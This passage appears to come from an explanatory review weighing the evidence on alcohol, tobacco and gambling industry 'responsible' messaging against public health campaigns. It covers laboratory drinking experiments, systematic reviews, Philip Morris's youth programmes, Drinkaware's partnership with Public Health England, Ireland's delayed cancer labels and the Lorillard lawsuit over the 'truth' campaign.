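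The averages also hide a lot of overlap between industry and public health advertisements. When the researchers ranked all 111 advertisements by how strongly they motivated people to drink less, 39% of the industry's fell in the bottom quarter and 17% in the top quarter. A handful of industry advertisements did better than most of the public health ones. The article reports *p*-values below 0.0001 for the uneven spread, which are too small for a comparison of 28 advertisements with 83 at these percentages. The test probably counted each of the 8,769 viewings separately. Counting each advertisement once gives a *p*-value of roughly 0.08, with about 11 of 28 industry advertisements in the bottom quarter against 17 of 83 public health ones.

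Brennan and colleagues expected the industry's advertisements to do worse because they make drinking look attractive. The advertisements did lead people to see drinkers as slightly more fun, but this perception had almost no correlation with motivation or intentions, so something else about the advertisements must explain the gap. One possibility is how unpleasant they are to watch. According to *Can counter‐advertising dilute marketing effects of alcohol sponsorship of elite sport*, a separate analysis of the 83 public health advertisements found that those showing harm to health with graphic images or a negative tone motivated people most.

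The experiment had no control group, so it can't show that either kind of advertisement works or that the industry's do harm. Cancer Council Victoria, a charity that employed Brennan and partly funded the study, nevertheless announced it under the title *New study shows alcohol harm reduction ads made by industry could undermine health messages*. An earlier experiment by Melanie Wakefield, who led the study of Philip Morris's advertisements for parents and was also on Brennan's team, did have a control group, which saw advertisements about other things. Viewers of public health advertisements were six or seven percentage points more likely than that group to intend to avoid alcohol. If the public health advertisements in Brennan's experiment worked about as well, the industry's, which scored about five points lower, would have had little effect in either direction. This is a rough inference,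 since the two experiments used different sets of advertisements.

### How much people drank in the laboratory

People don't always act on their stated intentions, so some researchers have measured how much people actually drink. They usually tell volunteers that the study is a taste test, let them drink as much as they like while rating the drinks, and then measure what is left in the glasses.

*The effects of responsible drinking messages on attentional allocation and drinking behaviour* (Moss, Albery and colleagues, 2015) found that students in a room fitted out as a pub drank more when posters promoting responsible drinking were on display. Brief online advice about responsible drinking offset the increase somewhat, but students who saw neither these posters nor the advice drank least. According to Kersbergen and Field (2017), in *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking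 Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements*, the posters came from Drinkaware, a British charity funded by alcohol companies. The comparison posters came from Change4Life, a government campaign about health in general. Moss is an unpaid scientific adviser to Drinkaware, but a wish to please the charity can't explain a finding that students drank more when its posters were on display.

The four experiments were small, with 50, 35, 80 and 60 participants, all students without drinking problems. The first two included only women. Each experiment compared groups of at most about 40 people. Experiments this small often miss real effects and tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

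Some of the same researchers then tried again with clearer posters. *Evaluating the interactive effects of responsible drinking messages and attentional bias* (Frings, Eskian and colleagues, 2017) compared a responsible drinking poster with a fitness poster that differed only in its text. Participants saw one of the posters in either the mock pub or an ordinary laboratory, then drank beer that they did not know was alcohol-free. Neither the poster nor the room affected how much they drank. The journal version, *Environmental context influences visual attention to responsible drinking messages* (Frings, Moss and colleagues, 2019), reports a sample of 100, or about 25 people for each combination of poster and room.

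The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Drinkaware posters were visually complex, and students wearing eye-trackers looked longer at the pictures of people enjoying alcohol than at the advice. The later experiment kept the pictures the same and changed only the words. Both results would make sense if the pictures encouraged drinking and the words had no effect, though samples this small would also produce such a disagreement by chance fairly often. In the mock pub, people looked at the responsible drinking poster for about six seconds in total and at the fitness poster for about twelve.

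Responsibility lines inside ordinary alcohol advertisements attract even less attention. Kersbergen and Field tracked the eyes of 62 people watching eight television advertisements, each with a link to Drinkaware's website. The lines were on screen for a total of 29 seconds, and people looked at them for an average of 0.19 seconds. Yet 57 of the 62 could pick the right web address from a list of four because most already knew it, so a survey of recall would have made the lines look successful.

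The same researchers showed 87 male drinkers one of three videos: a Drinkaware campaign film, a Heineken advertisement with the line "Dance more, drink slow", or a conventional Heineken advertisement. The men looked at the written advice for 43% of the time it was on screen in the Drinkaware film and 7% in the "Dance more, drink slow" advertisement. Plans for drinking in the following week did not differ between the groups. The experiment had no comparison video unrelated to alcohol, and with about 30 men per group it could have detected only a large difference.

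Advertisements that warn of specific harms have produced somewhat better results, at least on the urge to drink. *Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults* (Stautz and Marteau, 2016) randomly assigned 152 drinkers aged 18 to 25 to watch six advertisements warning about alcohol, six promoting it or six for other products. The urge to drink, scored from 8 to 56, was 3.8 points lower after the warnings than after advertisements for other products, and 5.5 points lower than after alcohol advertisements. The effect seemed to come from the warnings that viewers found most unpleasant.

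Stautz, Frings and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of alcohol-promoting and alcohol-warning advertisements on alcohol consumption*, repeated the comparison in a mock pub with 204 heavy drinkers of the same age and measured what they drank. This time the researchers predicted that the warnings would backfire, but they found no overall difference in drinking between the three groups. People who reacted more negatively to the warnings drank less, and the researchers concluded that unpleasant warnings reduce drinking. But they randomly assigned only the advertisements, and people who find the warnings upsetting may differ from other heavy drinkers in ways that also affect how much they drink.

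This trial had about 68 people per group, which is large for a study of this kind but still too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of about 18.5 percentage points in the share of their drinks that people consumed. Given the variation this figure implies, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group to detect a five-point difference reliably. None of the mock-pub experiments was nearly that large, and none measured what people drank in the days after the experiment.

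### What "drink responsibly" means to different people

One reason to expect little from responsibility messages is that they are vague. "Drink responsibly" doesn't specify an amount, so one person might take it as advice to stop after two glasses, while another might think a heavy night is fine if nobody drives home. Researchers call a message strategically ambiguous when its makers intend different parts of the audience to interpret it differently. A company can benefit from every interpretation, since cautious viewers think well of the company and heavy drinkers see no objection to their drinking.

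Smith, Atkin and Roznowski tested this idea in 2006 with responsible drinking advertisements from two large American beer companies. According to Mialon and McCambridge's summary, the 326 teenagers and young adults who watched them took different meanings from the same advertisements, and these meanings varied with age. Young people also thought the messages glamorised drinking and resembled ordinary marketing. Smith and colleagues concluded that such messages "can serve to subtly advance both industry sales and public relations interests".

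The experiment measured what viewers thought the advertisements meant, so the conclusion about sales is an inference. Young, Lewis and colleagues (2018) go further in *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm*. They cite the experiment as showing that the industry's responsible drinking campaigns are "ineffective at changing behaviour", although it did not test the campaigns' effect on behaviour.

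Adults also disagree about what the slogans mean. Jones, Hall and Kypri (2017), in *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?*, questioned 180 people in two Australian shopping districts about recent industry campaigns. Several slogans drew four or more different interpretations. According to Brennan and colleagues, these ranged from "know your limits" to "looking cool when you drink". Other slogans are clear but impractical. "Think when you drink", an American example, relies on drinkers' judgement just when alcohol is impairing it.

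It is harder to show that the ambiguity is deliberate. Jones and colleagues note that public health agencies and charities started the responsible drinking campaigns of the early 1970s, and that the industry took up the idea later. The agencies' definitions were no clearer than the industry's. Moss and Albery, in *The Science of Absent Evidence*, quote an American education body that in 1977 described the two responsible choices about alcohol as not using it and using it responsibly.

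Moss and Albery doubt that a single precise definition is possible. Two glasses of wine may be sensible for most adults but dangerous for someone on certain medicines. This is a fair objection to one rule for everybody, but it doesn't justify a slogan with no content. A message can give the official low-risk limit and add that some people should drink less or nothing, as the guideline labels in Yukon did in part. The vagueness can therefore be explained without a conspiracy, although a company that profits from heavy drinking has less reason than a health agency to correct it.

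### Reviews of the industry's programmes

Mialon and McCambridge searched seven databases in July 2017 for peer-reviewed studies of alcohol companies' corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities. They screened 750 records, read 76 articles in full and kept 21. Their search excluded local projects and anything that was part of a brand's own advertising. They found "no robust evidence that alcohol industry CSR initiatives reduce harmful drinking".

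This statement is accurate, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the programmes don't work. Few of the 21 studies could have detected a benefit. Several are commentaries, surveys of trade associations or analyses of company documents. Smith and colleagues' experiment is one of the few that showed messages to an audience. The largest study of programmes, by Esser and colleagues, covered 266 industry projects against drink-driving. The companies reported evaluating over a third of them, but only about three of those evaluations (3%) measured whether drink-driving fell, and none was rigorous.

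In their abstract, Mialon and McCambridge report a lack of robust evidence that the initiatives studied so far reduce harmful drinking, but conclude that these initiatives "do not contribute to the attainment of this goal". The evidence supports only the first statement. A lack of robust evidence means that nobody has looked properly, or that the studies were too weak to settle the question. Their conclusion would require good studies that could detect a worthwhile effect and did not find one.

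Even if nobody has shown that a programme failed, a company that spent large sums on it without measuring its effect can't expect credit for it, because the company had the money and the opportunity to find out. A regulator might also reasonably refuse to rely on such a programme.

There is more evidence on responsible drinking messages in general, whoever made them, but its quality is hardly better. Moss and Albery searched three databases for studies published up to June 2016 and found eight. They excluded messages that simply described harms. The largest study had 227 participants divided among four versions of a message. The reviewers could not combine the results because the studies used different media (television, leaflets, websites and posters) and measured different outcomes (attitudes, intentions or drinking).

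The reviewers detected some benefit in every study except Moss's own poster experiments, seven of the eight in all. But in several of the seven, the benefit was confined to attitudes or intentions, or to some of the participants. Of the four studies that measured drinking, one found less drinking, one found more and two found no effect. The reviewers drew no firm conclusion. The study that found less drinking, an Australian trial from 1989 by Barber and colleagues, tested a television advertisement for controlled drinking. Drinking fell only among people who had also received a letter telling them to expect the advertisement, and the trial had 96 participants in four groups.

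### Reviews of labels

*Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a 2022 rapid review, covers ten studies of messages linked to the industry. The reviewers judged that the industry's labels had limited efficacy. The labels tended to be small and voluntary, people seldom remembered them, and some respondents found their purpose confusing. When one of the surveys was done, about a third of alcohol products in Australia had such a label, usually on the back and covering less than 5% of the packaging.

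These findings are as much about a label's size and position as about who wrote it. A government label that covered 5% of the back of a bottle would probably do no better, and the small American government warning has had little measurable effect on how much people drink. *The effectiveness of alcohol label information for increasing knowledge and awareness*, a 2023 review by Edmunds, Gold and colleagues, looked at whether labels help people understand health risks, alcohol units and low-risk drinking guidelines, and concluded that the format of the label matters.

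The industry still chooses most of what British drinkers read on a bottle. The Institute of Alcohol Studies describes an audit of 530 products, published in 2026 by two campaigning organisations. Nine in ten carried industry messaging, 6.7% carried a health warning and 1% carried a cancer warning.

Researchers have also tested more specific messages. A 2026 scoping review, which the French Institut national du cancer summarises, found 121 studies of messages linking alcohol to cancer, with 236 different wordings. Most of the studies appeared within the past decade, and 62% concerned labels. The most common type of wording made a plain claim about risk, such as "alcohol increases cancer risk". A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without pooling the effects, so the number of studies doesn't show that such messages reduce drinking.

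### Industry and independent campaigns compared

The most direct attempt to combine the two literatures is a Canadian rapid review completed on 30 April 2026, *What is the effect of industry- and public health-funded alcohol messages* (Neil-Sztramko, Clark and colleagues, 2026). It covers studies of any alcohol message, from leaflets to social media, and outcomes from awareness to hospital use. It concludes that messages promoting safe drinking "may be more effective" when they come from public health or non-profit organisations than from commercial companies or crown corporations.

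The word "may" is weak, and it is the standard wording for low certainty under GRADE, which many reviewers use to rate the certainty of evidence. The conclusion fits the small difference found in Brennan and colleagues' experiment, which they described as the first to compare the two kinds of alcohol advertisement directly.

Crown corporations are state-owned companies, and here the reviewers mean those that must make a profit as well as protect public health. Several Canadian provinces sell alcohol through such companies. The review therefore groups a government that sells alcohol with private brewers, which suggests that the conflict of interest comes from selling the product and can exist under public ownership.

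The advantage of an independent message depends on how well independent campaigns work, and their record on drinking is poor. Young and colleagues searched eight databases up to July 2016 and found 24 studies of mass media campaigns about alcohol, excluding campaigns against drink-driving and those on college campuses. None of the studies described the campaigns as industry-funded. Thirteen measured consumption.

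Six of these compared people exposed to a campaign with people who were not, or followed the same audience over time. Five found no statistically significant change in drinking, and the reviewers rated four of those five as moderate or strong in quality. In the sixth, Barber's trial, typical daily drinking fell by 47% among people who got both the letter and the advertisement, but the reviewers rated the trial as weak. Four others looked for a link between awareness of a campaign and drinking, and two found one. In the better of these two, older teenagers who became more aware of a campaign were less likely to go on to binge drink, but such a link may reflect selective recall.

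Five null results, mostly from reasonable studies, come closer to showing no benefit than anything in the literature on industry programmes. They don't prove that campaigns can't work, because the studies could have missed small effects. Seven of the thirteen campaigns aimed only at changes other than reduced drinking, such as better knowledge or more people seeking treatment, and some achieved them. People generally learned something, especially where they had known little before. In Scotland, new referrals for alcoholism rose by 65% after a television and radio campaign, though that study had no comparison area.

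Public bodies have not run alcohol harm reduction campaigns very often, either. *Alcohol harm reduction advertisements*, the study from which Brennan's team took its 83 public health advertisements, counts 72 campaigns across the English-speaking countries between 2006 and 2014, or about eight a year. Ordinary alcohol advertising ran continuously. Few of the campaigns had published evaluations, so the Canadian and British reviewers were comparing small amounts of evidence on both sides.

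One of those campaigns, run in Western Australia, warned women about alcohol and cancer. Brennan and colleagues cite it because the share of people drinking more than two drinks a day who intended to cut down rose by 3.4 percentage points at the first follow-up and 10.5 at the second. These rises are similar to the gap of about five points between public health and industry advertisements. But Young and colleagues' review lists the campaign among those with no significant difference in how much people drank, so Brennan and colleagues' result might not extend to actual drinking.

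## How companies shaped or weakened the messages

Most of the industry messages that researchers tested on gamblers and drinkers named no harm, and those tests can't explain why. To find out how such messages came about, researchers have used company papers from lawsuits, letters that public agencies released under freedom-of-information laws, and the wording of the campaigns. These sources can show what company staff wanted, whom they met and which words they changed, but not whether anyone smoked, gambled or drank differently as a result. They are also incomplete, because lawyers ask for papers that help their case and agencies release only what a request covers. Most of the researchers who study these sources favour stricter regulation, so it matters whether a claim rests on what an executive wrote or on a researcher's reading of it.

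### The theme of Philip Morris's youth campaign

Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 tobacco industry documents, released through lawsuits in the 1990s, about youth smoking programmes. According to UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), they found no sign that the programmes ever discussed addiction or any other danger of smoking. The programmes often presented smoking as a choice for adults. Staff at the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, hoped this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

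In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as a legislative tool. In 1991 Philip Morris planned to judge its "youth initiatives" by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and more laws that suited it. Landman and colleagues found detailed assessments of publicity and legislation, but no company study of whether the programmes kept young people from smoking.

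A 1991 Tobacco Institute discussion paper, quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, helps explain the choice of theme. Its aims were to prove that the industry was discouraging youth smoking, to strengthen the belief that peer pressure rather than advertising caused it, and to make anti-smoking groups look extreme. A lesson in saying no to friends suits the second aim because it implies that friends are the problem. In a 1994 memo about a youth campaign for Latin America, a Philip Morris corporate affairs director gave "increasing pressure from anti-tobacco forces" as the reason for acting (quoted in the International Tobacco Accountability Bulletin's *Tobacco Industry "Youth Smoking Prevention" Programs*, 2002).

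All these papers are older than "Think. Don't Smoke", and the company's motives could have changed by 1998. The best evidence on that campaign is the *Written Direct Examination of Carolyn Levy*, who ran it. The US Department of Justice submitted this testimony in its racketeering case against the cigarette makers. Levy corrected many of the answers that government lawyers had proposed, so the document contains her defence as well as their accusations.

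Levy was an experimental psychologist who had overseen Philip Morris's market research before she took charge of its new Youth Smoking Prevention Department in 1998. Neither she nor her successor, Howard Willard, had a background in preventing youth smoking. When Levy took charge, Congress was considering a bill that would have fined companies if youth smoking did not fall by set amounts. Levy denied that the bill was the reason for the new department. She said the chief executive had created it mainly to carry out the company's mission and values, though she agreed that he also wanted to change the public's view that the company was doing too little.

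At a national sales meeting, one of Levy's colleagues showed a slide that listed "Protecting our business" and "Fulfilling our mission/Being responsible" as rationales for the programme. Levy accepted that protecting the business was one reason, and said employees needed to hear how the programme served the company's long-term interests. Consultants also offered to find the best reply to people who asked why a company would shrink its own market. The reply had to be clear and believable, and succeed in "increasing positive feelings about Philip Morris while minimizing suspicion". Levy thought the company had tested some replies in focus groups. She said health groups and others kept resisting the company's offers to fund prevention, so it had to persuade them that it was sincere.

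Levy's staff checked that children understood each advertisement before it ran and later measured how many people had noticed it, but nobody in her department tested whether the advertisements reduced smoking. Neither her salary nor her bonus depended on youth smoking rates. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* reports that companies counted "media hits" and tracked their image. It also reports that Philip Morris had a long-running plan, Project Sunrise, to restore its reputation and deflect regulation.

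Levy argued that nobody could separate the effect of the company's advertisements from that of the other campaigns on air. But she accepted that a randomised experiment, showing an advertisement to some children and not others, was possible in theory, and she knew that researchers had compared towns with and without anti-smoking advertising before national campaigns began. Wakefield and colleagues later used television ratings to estimate the effect of company advertisements, so measurement was difficult but possible. Levy's better point was that she knew of no organisation that ran such experiments before airing its own anti-smoking commercials.

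She also testified that the company had tested whether each advertisement changed children's intentions to smoke. When the lawyers asked whether it had measured openness to smoking, she said instead that testing had shown the message was clear.

The company learned early that its message about choice was weak with the teenagers most likely to smoke. In early 1999, within months of the launch, the market research firm Teenage Research Unlimited ran 20 focus groups with young people at risk of using tobacco. It concluded that the idea of choice was too weak to make them stop and think, and advised against building campaigns on it. Some participants pointed out that a choice includes choosing to smoke, "which is what the tobacco companies really want". The company aimed the advertisements at 10- to 14-year-olds and relied on the school programmes it funded to reach 15- to 17-year-olds. Targeting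 younger children was reasonable, since about 30% of Americans in their thirties remembered trying a cigarette before they turned 14.

Levy read the report but changed no advertisements because of it, although later ones showed a wider range of young people. A company document of suggested replies included the question of whether the study was about prevention or "industry-bashing". California, Massachusetts and Arizona had paid for the research, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and had their own anti-smoking campaigns, so the company had some reason to be wary. But the American Legacy Foundation's surveys in 2000 also found that teenagers open to smoking were less receptive to the Philip Morris advertisements.

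The reason for leaving out disease and addiction must partly be inferred. Willard said publicly that young people respond better to immediate problems, which is a respectable view in advertising but doesn't explain the advertisements for parents. Judge Kessler, who heard the racketeering case, found that the companies never suggested that parents tell their children how many people smoking kills, or that parents stop smoking themselves. Some of those parents were customers, and an advertisement that persuaded them to quit would have immediately reduced the company's sales.

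The company also had legal reasons for caution. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris's later programmes to help smokers quit, lists defence in lawsuits among companies' uses for youth programmes. A council that included legal and corporate affairs staff reviewed the advertisements before they aired. Levy said the council's task was to make sure the message was clear, and her testimony does not establish that it removed any health warnings. Kessler concluded more broadly that internal documents "suggest" the companies designed their youth programmes for public relations rather than effectiveness.

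The budgets fit her view. Philip Morris planned to spend $110 million on youth smoking prevention in 2003, about 1.5% of the more than $7.1 billion it spent on sales incentives and product promotions. In 2021, American cigarette companies spent $1.8 million on youth prevention advertisements and $8.0 billion on marketing, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. This is what one would expect if the programmes had mainly served to hold off legislation, though falling youth smoking and years of criticism from health groups could also explain some of the drop in prevention spending.

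### The wording of "When the fun stops, stop"

In 2014 British bookmakers were also under pressure over high-stakes gaming machines in betting shops and the amount of gambling advertising on television. That year William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power founded the Senet Group. They promised to stop advertising the machines in their shop windows and to give a fifth of the window space to responsible gambling messages. "When the fun stops, stop" became the group's main message.

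The best-known design printed "fun" in larger letters than any other word. The slogan also implies that gambling is fun until something goes wrong, and it relies on gamblers to notice when that happens and stop, which is especially hard for people with a gambling problem.

In 2021, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues argued that the slogan presented gambling as harmless entertainment and made harm the gambler's own responsibility. They found no good evidence that it worked. The Senet Group defended it with surveys in which gamblers recognised the slogan or said it had made them more careful. These surveys measured recall and opinion, much as Philip Morris's had, and the later experiments found no reduction in betting.

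The evidence about motives is weaker for gambling than for tobacco. No lawsuit has made bookmakers' internal documents public, as American lawsuits did with cigarette makers' documents, so researchers have had to rely mainly on published material. They can show that the slogan came from a body set up by companies under political pressure, but not whether anyone enlarged "fun" to promote gambling or simply because it made a striking poster.

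### What alcohol charities told people about cancer

Besides using slogans, alcohol companies have paid for organisations that give health information to the public. *Under the influence* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and Petticrew, 2023), an overview of these organisations, traces industry funding of alcohol education to the 1950s. American distillers, working with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, began by funding research that treated alcoholism, rather than drinking, as the problem. In the 1980s their trade association tried to persuade the public that "alcohol abuse rather than use" caused the harm.

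Philip Morris also owned a brewery, Miller, so the tobacco lawsuits made some of the beer industry's files public too. In 1996 Miller's vice-president of corporate affairs told an industry group that its first priority must be "protecting and promoting the social acceptability of our product", and that alcohol education would be critical to this. The remark was about strategy for the whole industry, not any particular leaflet, but it explains why a brewer might pay for education that would seem bad for business.

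Cancer is a good test of this kind of education, because the risk begins at low levels of drinking and a message about "abuse" misses much of it. In 2018 Mark Petticrew and colleagues published an analysis of how 27 industry-funded organisations covered cancer on their websites and in other documents. Some organisations left the subject out or disputed the link. Others mentioned cancer but misdescribed the risk, or discussed so many other causes that alcohol's effect was hard to see. They did this most often with breast and bowel cancer, which are both common.

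A text can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a website says that age, family history, weight and many other factors affect a woman's risk of breast cancer, and that alcohol may be one of them. Each factor is real, but a reader could easily miss that alcohol causes breast cancer and that drinking less would lower the risk.

The researchers used their own judgement to decide what counted as distortion, but their finding is more convincing because later work points the same way. The 2023 overview cites studies that found such organisations gave misleading information about drinking in pregnancy and about heart disease. It also describes a randomised trial in which people read about alcohol and breast cancer in either extracts from industry-funded organisations or accurate statements from independent health bodies. Those who read the industry-funded text had 58% higher odds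 of being unsure about the link. If 20% of the other group were unsure, about 28% of this group would be. The trial measured uncertainty just after reading, not how much people drank, but it shows that wording can affect what people believe.

The organisations rejected the 2018 analysis, and the International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which the largest drinks producers fund, stood by the information it published. Representatives of industry-funded organisations have also written to academic journals to dispute research about them. Bartlett and McCambridge, who studied such letters in 2021, thought the writers were trying to discredit the research. Replying to criticism is normal in science, and an interested party can still be right about a study's methods. But a government agency soon made the same complaint about cancer against its own partner, Drinkaware, the best-known British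 organisation of this kind.

### Drinkaware and "Drink Free Days"

In 2018 and 2019, Drinkaware and Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran the "Drink Free Days" campaign. It encouraged middle-aged people in Britain to take some days off alcohol every week, and mentioned weight gain, blood pressure and cancer. Drinkaware began in 2004 as a website of the Portman Group, the alcohol industry's social responsibility body, which made it a separate charity in 2006. Drinks producers, supermarkets and other retailers fund it through voluntary donations.

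Maani, van Schalkwyk and Petticrew (2024), in *The Perils of Partnership*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain 186 pages of correspondence and other records from the agency. The records cover its chief executive's dealings with Drinkaware and the Portman Group from January 2015, well before the campaign, to March 2019.

In July 2016 the Portman Group wrote to Duncan Selbie, chief executive of Public Health England, about matters that could "damage partnership working", including the agency's review of evidence on the price, availability and marketing of alcohol and the government's new drinking guideline. The guideline had cut the low-risk limit for men to 14 units a week (140 millilitres of pure alcohol), and the group complained that this had moved about 2.5 million men from "low risk" to "increasing risk" overnight. In October it asked the agency to keep anyone linked to the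 Institute of Alcohol Studies or the temperance movement off its panel of expert advisers. It promised to support the agency's work where it could and said it expected public support in return.

Selbie kept meeting both bodies. In October 2017 he told the Portman Group that he wanted the agency's relationship with the alcohol industry to be more like its relationship with food companies. In May 2018 he agreed with Drinkaware on a multi-year campaign to promote "responsible drinking". The agency would contribute its marketing expertise and its health brand, One You, but could not promise cash. Drinkaware would bring "significant moneys". Selbie announced the partnership at Drinkaware's conference. The agency does not seem to have consulted its alcohol advisers.

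The Association of Directors of Public Health, which represents local health chiefs, objected that summer. According to Drinkaware, the association fully supported the message and opposed only Drinkaware's involvement, because of its funders. Drinkaware replied that it was "a totally independent body" and asked for any evidence to the contrary. On 29 August Selbie met the Alcohol Leadership Board, a group of about 50 medical colleges, charities and public bodies, and its members strongly urged him to withdraw. He told Drinkaware that withdrawing was "not going to happen".

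In the week before the launch, Selbie raised the question of whether alcohol causes cancer or contributes to it, on which Drinkaware and the agency disagreed. He wrote that the evidence supported "cause" and asked for every effort to resolve the matter the next day. After a meeting, he recorded that the two bodies would jointly commission a review of Drinkaware's website, which had about 10 million visitors a year, and that the agency would be glad to join Drinkaware's medical advisory panel. Drinkaware insisted on proposing the terms of the review itself and on sending any recommendations to its own board. Selbie accepted both conditions.

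After the launch, an agency official suggested that Drinkaware link from its homepage to the agency's review of alcohol policies. The review covered measures such as higher prices, which industry-funded websites tend not to discuss. The link would have been useful to readers, but the official recommended it because it would help in "closing down the criticisms of these ivory tower professors".

In these emails, the agency and Drinkaware influence each other. The agency pressed Drinkaware to be plainer about cancer, and had more power to do so than any outside critic. When the *BMJ* asked about the partnership, Selbie defended Drinkaware, saying it was "not the alcohol industry". In a survey of more than 2,000 British adults after the campaign, 32% thought better of Drinkaware because of the partnership and 34% found it more credible. According to the agency's evaluation, people who searched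 for the campaign online often reached Drinkaware's website instead of the campaign's own.

Maani and colleagues also argue that the campaign, which promoted days off alcohol, took the place of something more useful. No national campaign had promoted the 14-unit guideline, which the Portman Group disliked. The outcome suited the group, but none of the quoted emails shows the Portman Group or Drinkaware asking the agency to avoid the guideline. Taking days off is also simple advice, and even the directors of public health seem to have supported it. The correspondence is therefore better evidence that the industry had privileged access than that it changed the message. Maani and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the released papers may be only a small part of the communication between the three organisations.

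A small group of researchers wrote much of this literature. Petticrew and Maani worked on the cancer analysis, the study of the gambling slogan and both articles about alcohol charities. The official emails they quote are evidence regardless of who quotes them, but agreement between their studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams.

Partnerships like this one work partly because the public does not know who pays for the charity. In Australia, a survey of weekly drinkers found that only 37% knew the industry funded DrinkWise, the country's main industry-funded alcohol organisation, while 84.1% believed that it received government money. (It had in fact received some in its early years.)

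In 2016, another team, led by the Australian researcher Simone Pettigrew, tried to work out the purpose of DrinkWise's "How to Drink Properly" campaign without access to internal documents. The campaign aimed to make moderate drinking look stylish and drunkenness look foolish. The researchers showed one of its advertisements to 48 drinkers aged 18 to 21 in Perth and analysed their responses. Most of them drank at high-risk levels, but they did not recognise themselves in the drunk characters and saw no need to change. They found the advertisement entertaining and in keeping with how people their age drank.

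Pettigrew's team called this "reverse engineering" the campaign's strategic intent. The reactions are a good reason to doubt that the advertisement would reduce drinking, but they are weak evidence of what DrinkWise intended, because well-meaning campaigns can also fail, as several public health campaigns on alcohol did.

### Ireland's cancer labels

Companies can also delay or stop a message without changing its wording. In Yukon, the threat of a lawsuit led to the removal of a cancer label within a month, and cigarette makers' appeals delayed the American corrective statements for eleven years. Voluntary schemes can have a similar effect if they persuade a government that it doesn't need a rule. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. According to the article, the document showed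 that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, but promoted them anyway to head off compulsory rules and gain access to ministers.

Alcohol companies had the same worry. In 1986 a vice-president of the American distillers' association warned that if controls on the availability of alcohol spread around the world, "there will be no industry as we know it". In 2022 the Scottish government consulted on minimum unit pricing, which sets a lowest legal price for each unit of alcohol. In its response, the Portman Group cited "Drink Free Days" as one way the industry was already helping to reduce harm.

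Ireland went ahead with compulsory health warnings on alcohol. Its Public Health (Alcohol) Act of 2018 provided for them, and in May 2023 the health minister signed regulations that set out the details. Containers would have to carry warnings that drinking causes liver disease and that alcohol is directly linked to fatal cancers, along with a pregnancy symbol and the amounts of alcohol and calories. Producers had until 22 May 2026 to prepare.

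European associations of wine, beer and spirits producers complained to the European Commission that a separate Irish label would divide the single market. Several wine-producing countries also objected, and other governments raised the matter at the World Trade Organization. The Commission did not block the regulations, but in July 2025 the Irish government postponed the start date to 3 September 2028, citing uncertainty in world trade. The United States was then threatening higher tariffs on European goods.

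The trade argument is weaker for exports, because the rule covers containers sold in Ireland and not whiskey shipped to America. It is stronger for importers, who would need special labels for a market of about five million people, and for a government that did not want to give Washington another grievance. Drinks companies had wanted a delay. Their letters to ministers can show what they asked for and when, but not what ministers would have decided without them, because the tariff threat was real and came at a convenient time for the companies.

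By the new date, almost ten years will have passed since the Act. The delay also means nobody can yet measure the labels' effect by comparing Irish alcohol sales before and after compulsory warnings.

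## How funding rules affected the independence and reach of campaigns

Ireland's government wrote its own cancer warning for alcohol and then postponed it for years. A campaign is even easier to stop, because it needs new money every year. Since 1988 several schemes have taken money from tobacco and gambling companies, or from their customers, and given it to others to spend on preventing harm. They differ in who appoints the people in charge, what those people may not say, and what happened when money or political support fell.

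### The settlement that paid for "truth"

The 1998 settlement between the largest American cigarette makers and 46 states was worth $206 billion, of which the American Legacy Foundation was owed about $1.7 billion, or less than 1%. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, which later interpreted the agreement, the companies owed the foundation $25 million a year for nine years, plus $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years for public education. Slater, in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, puts the companies' own spending on advertising and promotion in 1999 at $8.24 billion, about 33 times what they paid for public education that year.

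The companies had no say in who ran the foundation. National associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two directors, and those six chose five more. William Sorrell, Vermont's attorney general, was chairman when the lawsuit described below reached its final appeal, according to WNYC Studios. Officials from the states that had sued the companies therefore oversaw the advertisements.

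The companies did get limits on the content of the foundation's advertising. It could address only the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco use, and it could not be a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person, company or government agency, "whether individually or collectively". The agreement did not define "personal attack" or "vilification", and the "truth" campaign was built on exposing how the companies behaved.

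### Lorillard's lawsuit

In early 2002 Lorillard announced that it planned to sue the American Legacy Foundation for vilifying it. The foundation went to court first, asking a Delaware judge to rule that Lorillard could not sue, because the foundation had not been a party to the settlement, as California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads* reported.

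Lorillard's case centred on four advertisements. In "Shredder", two young people with megaphones stand outside a tobacco company's offices and offer the staff a giant shredder for embarrassing documents. They feed it a 1981 report that describes today's teenager as "tomorrow's potential regular customer". In "Hypnosis", a van drives past executives' large houses at night, playing a soothing recording that urges them to find other jobs. In "Lie Detector", people try to deliver a lie detector to a marketing executive. In "Dog Walker", a radio advertisement, a man telephones Lorillard and offers to sell it his dogs' urine because urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

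The lower court ruled for the foundation in 2005, partly because a phrase such as "Big Tobacco" did not identify any company specifically enough. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2006 because the clause covered companies "collectively", so an advertisement about "tobacco guys" could break it. The court still ruled for the foundation because it read the banned terms narrowly. Lorillard wanted "vilification" to mean anything that lowered the standing of tobacco companies, which would have banned almost any advertisement about their conduct. The court took the word's core meaning to be a denunciation that is both unfounded and abusive or slanderous.

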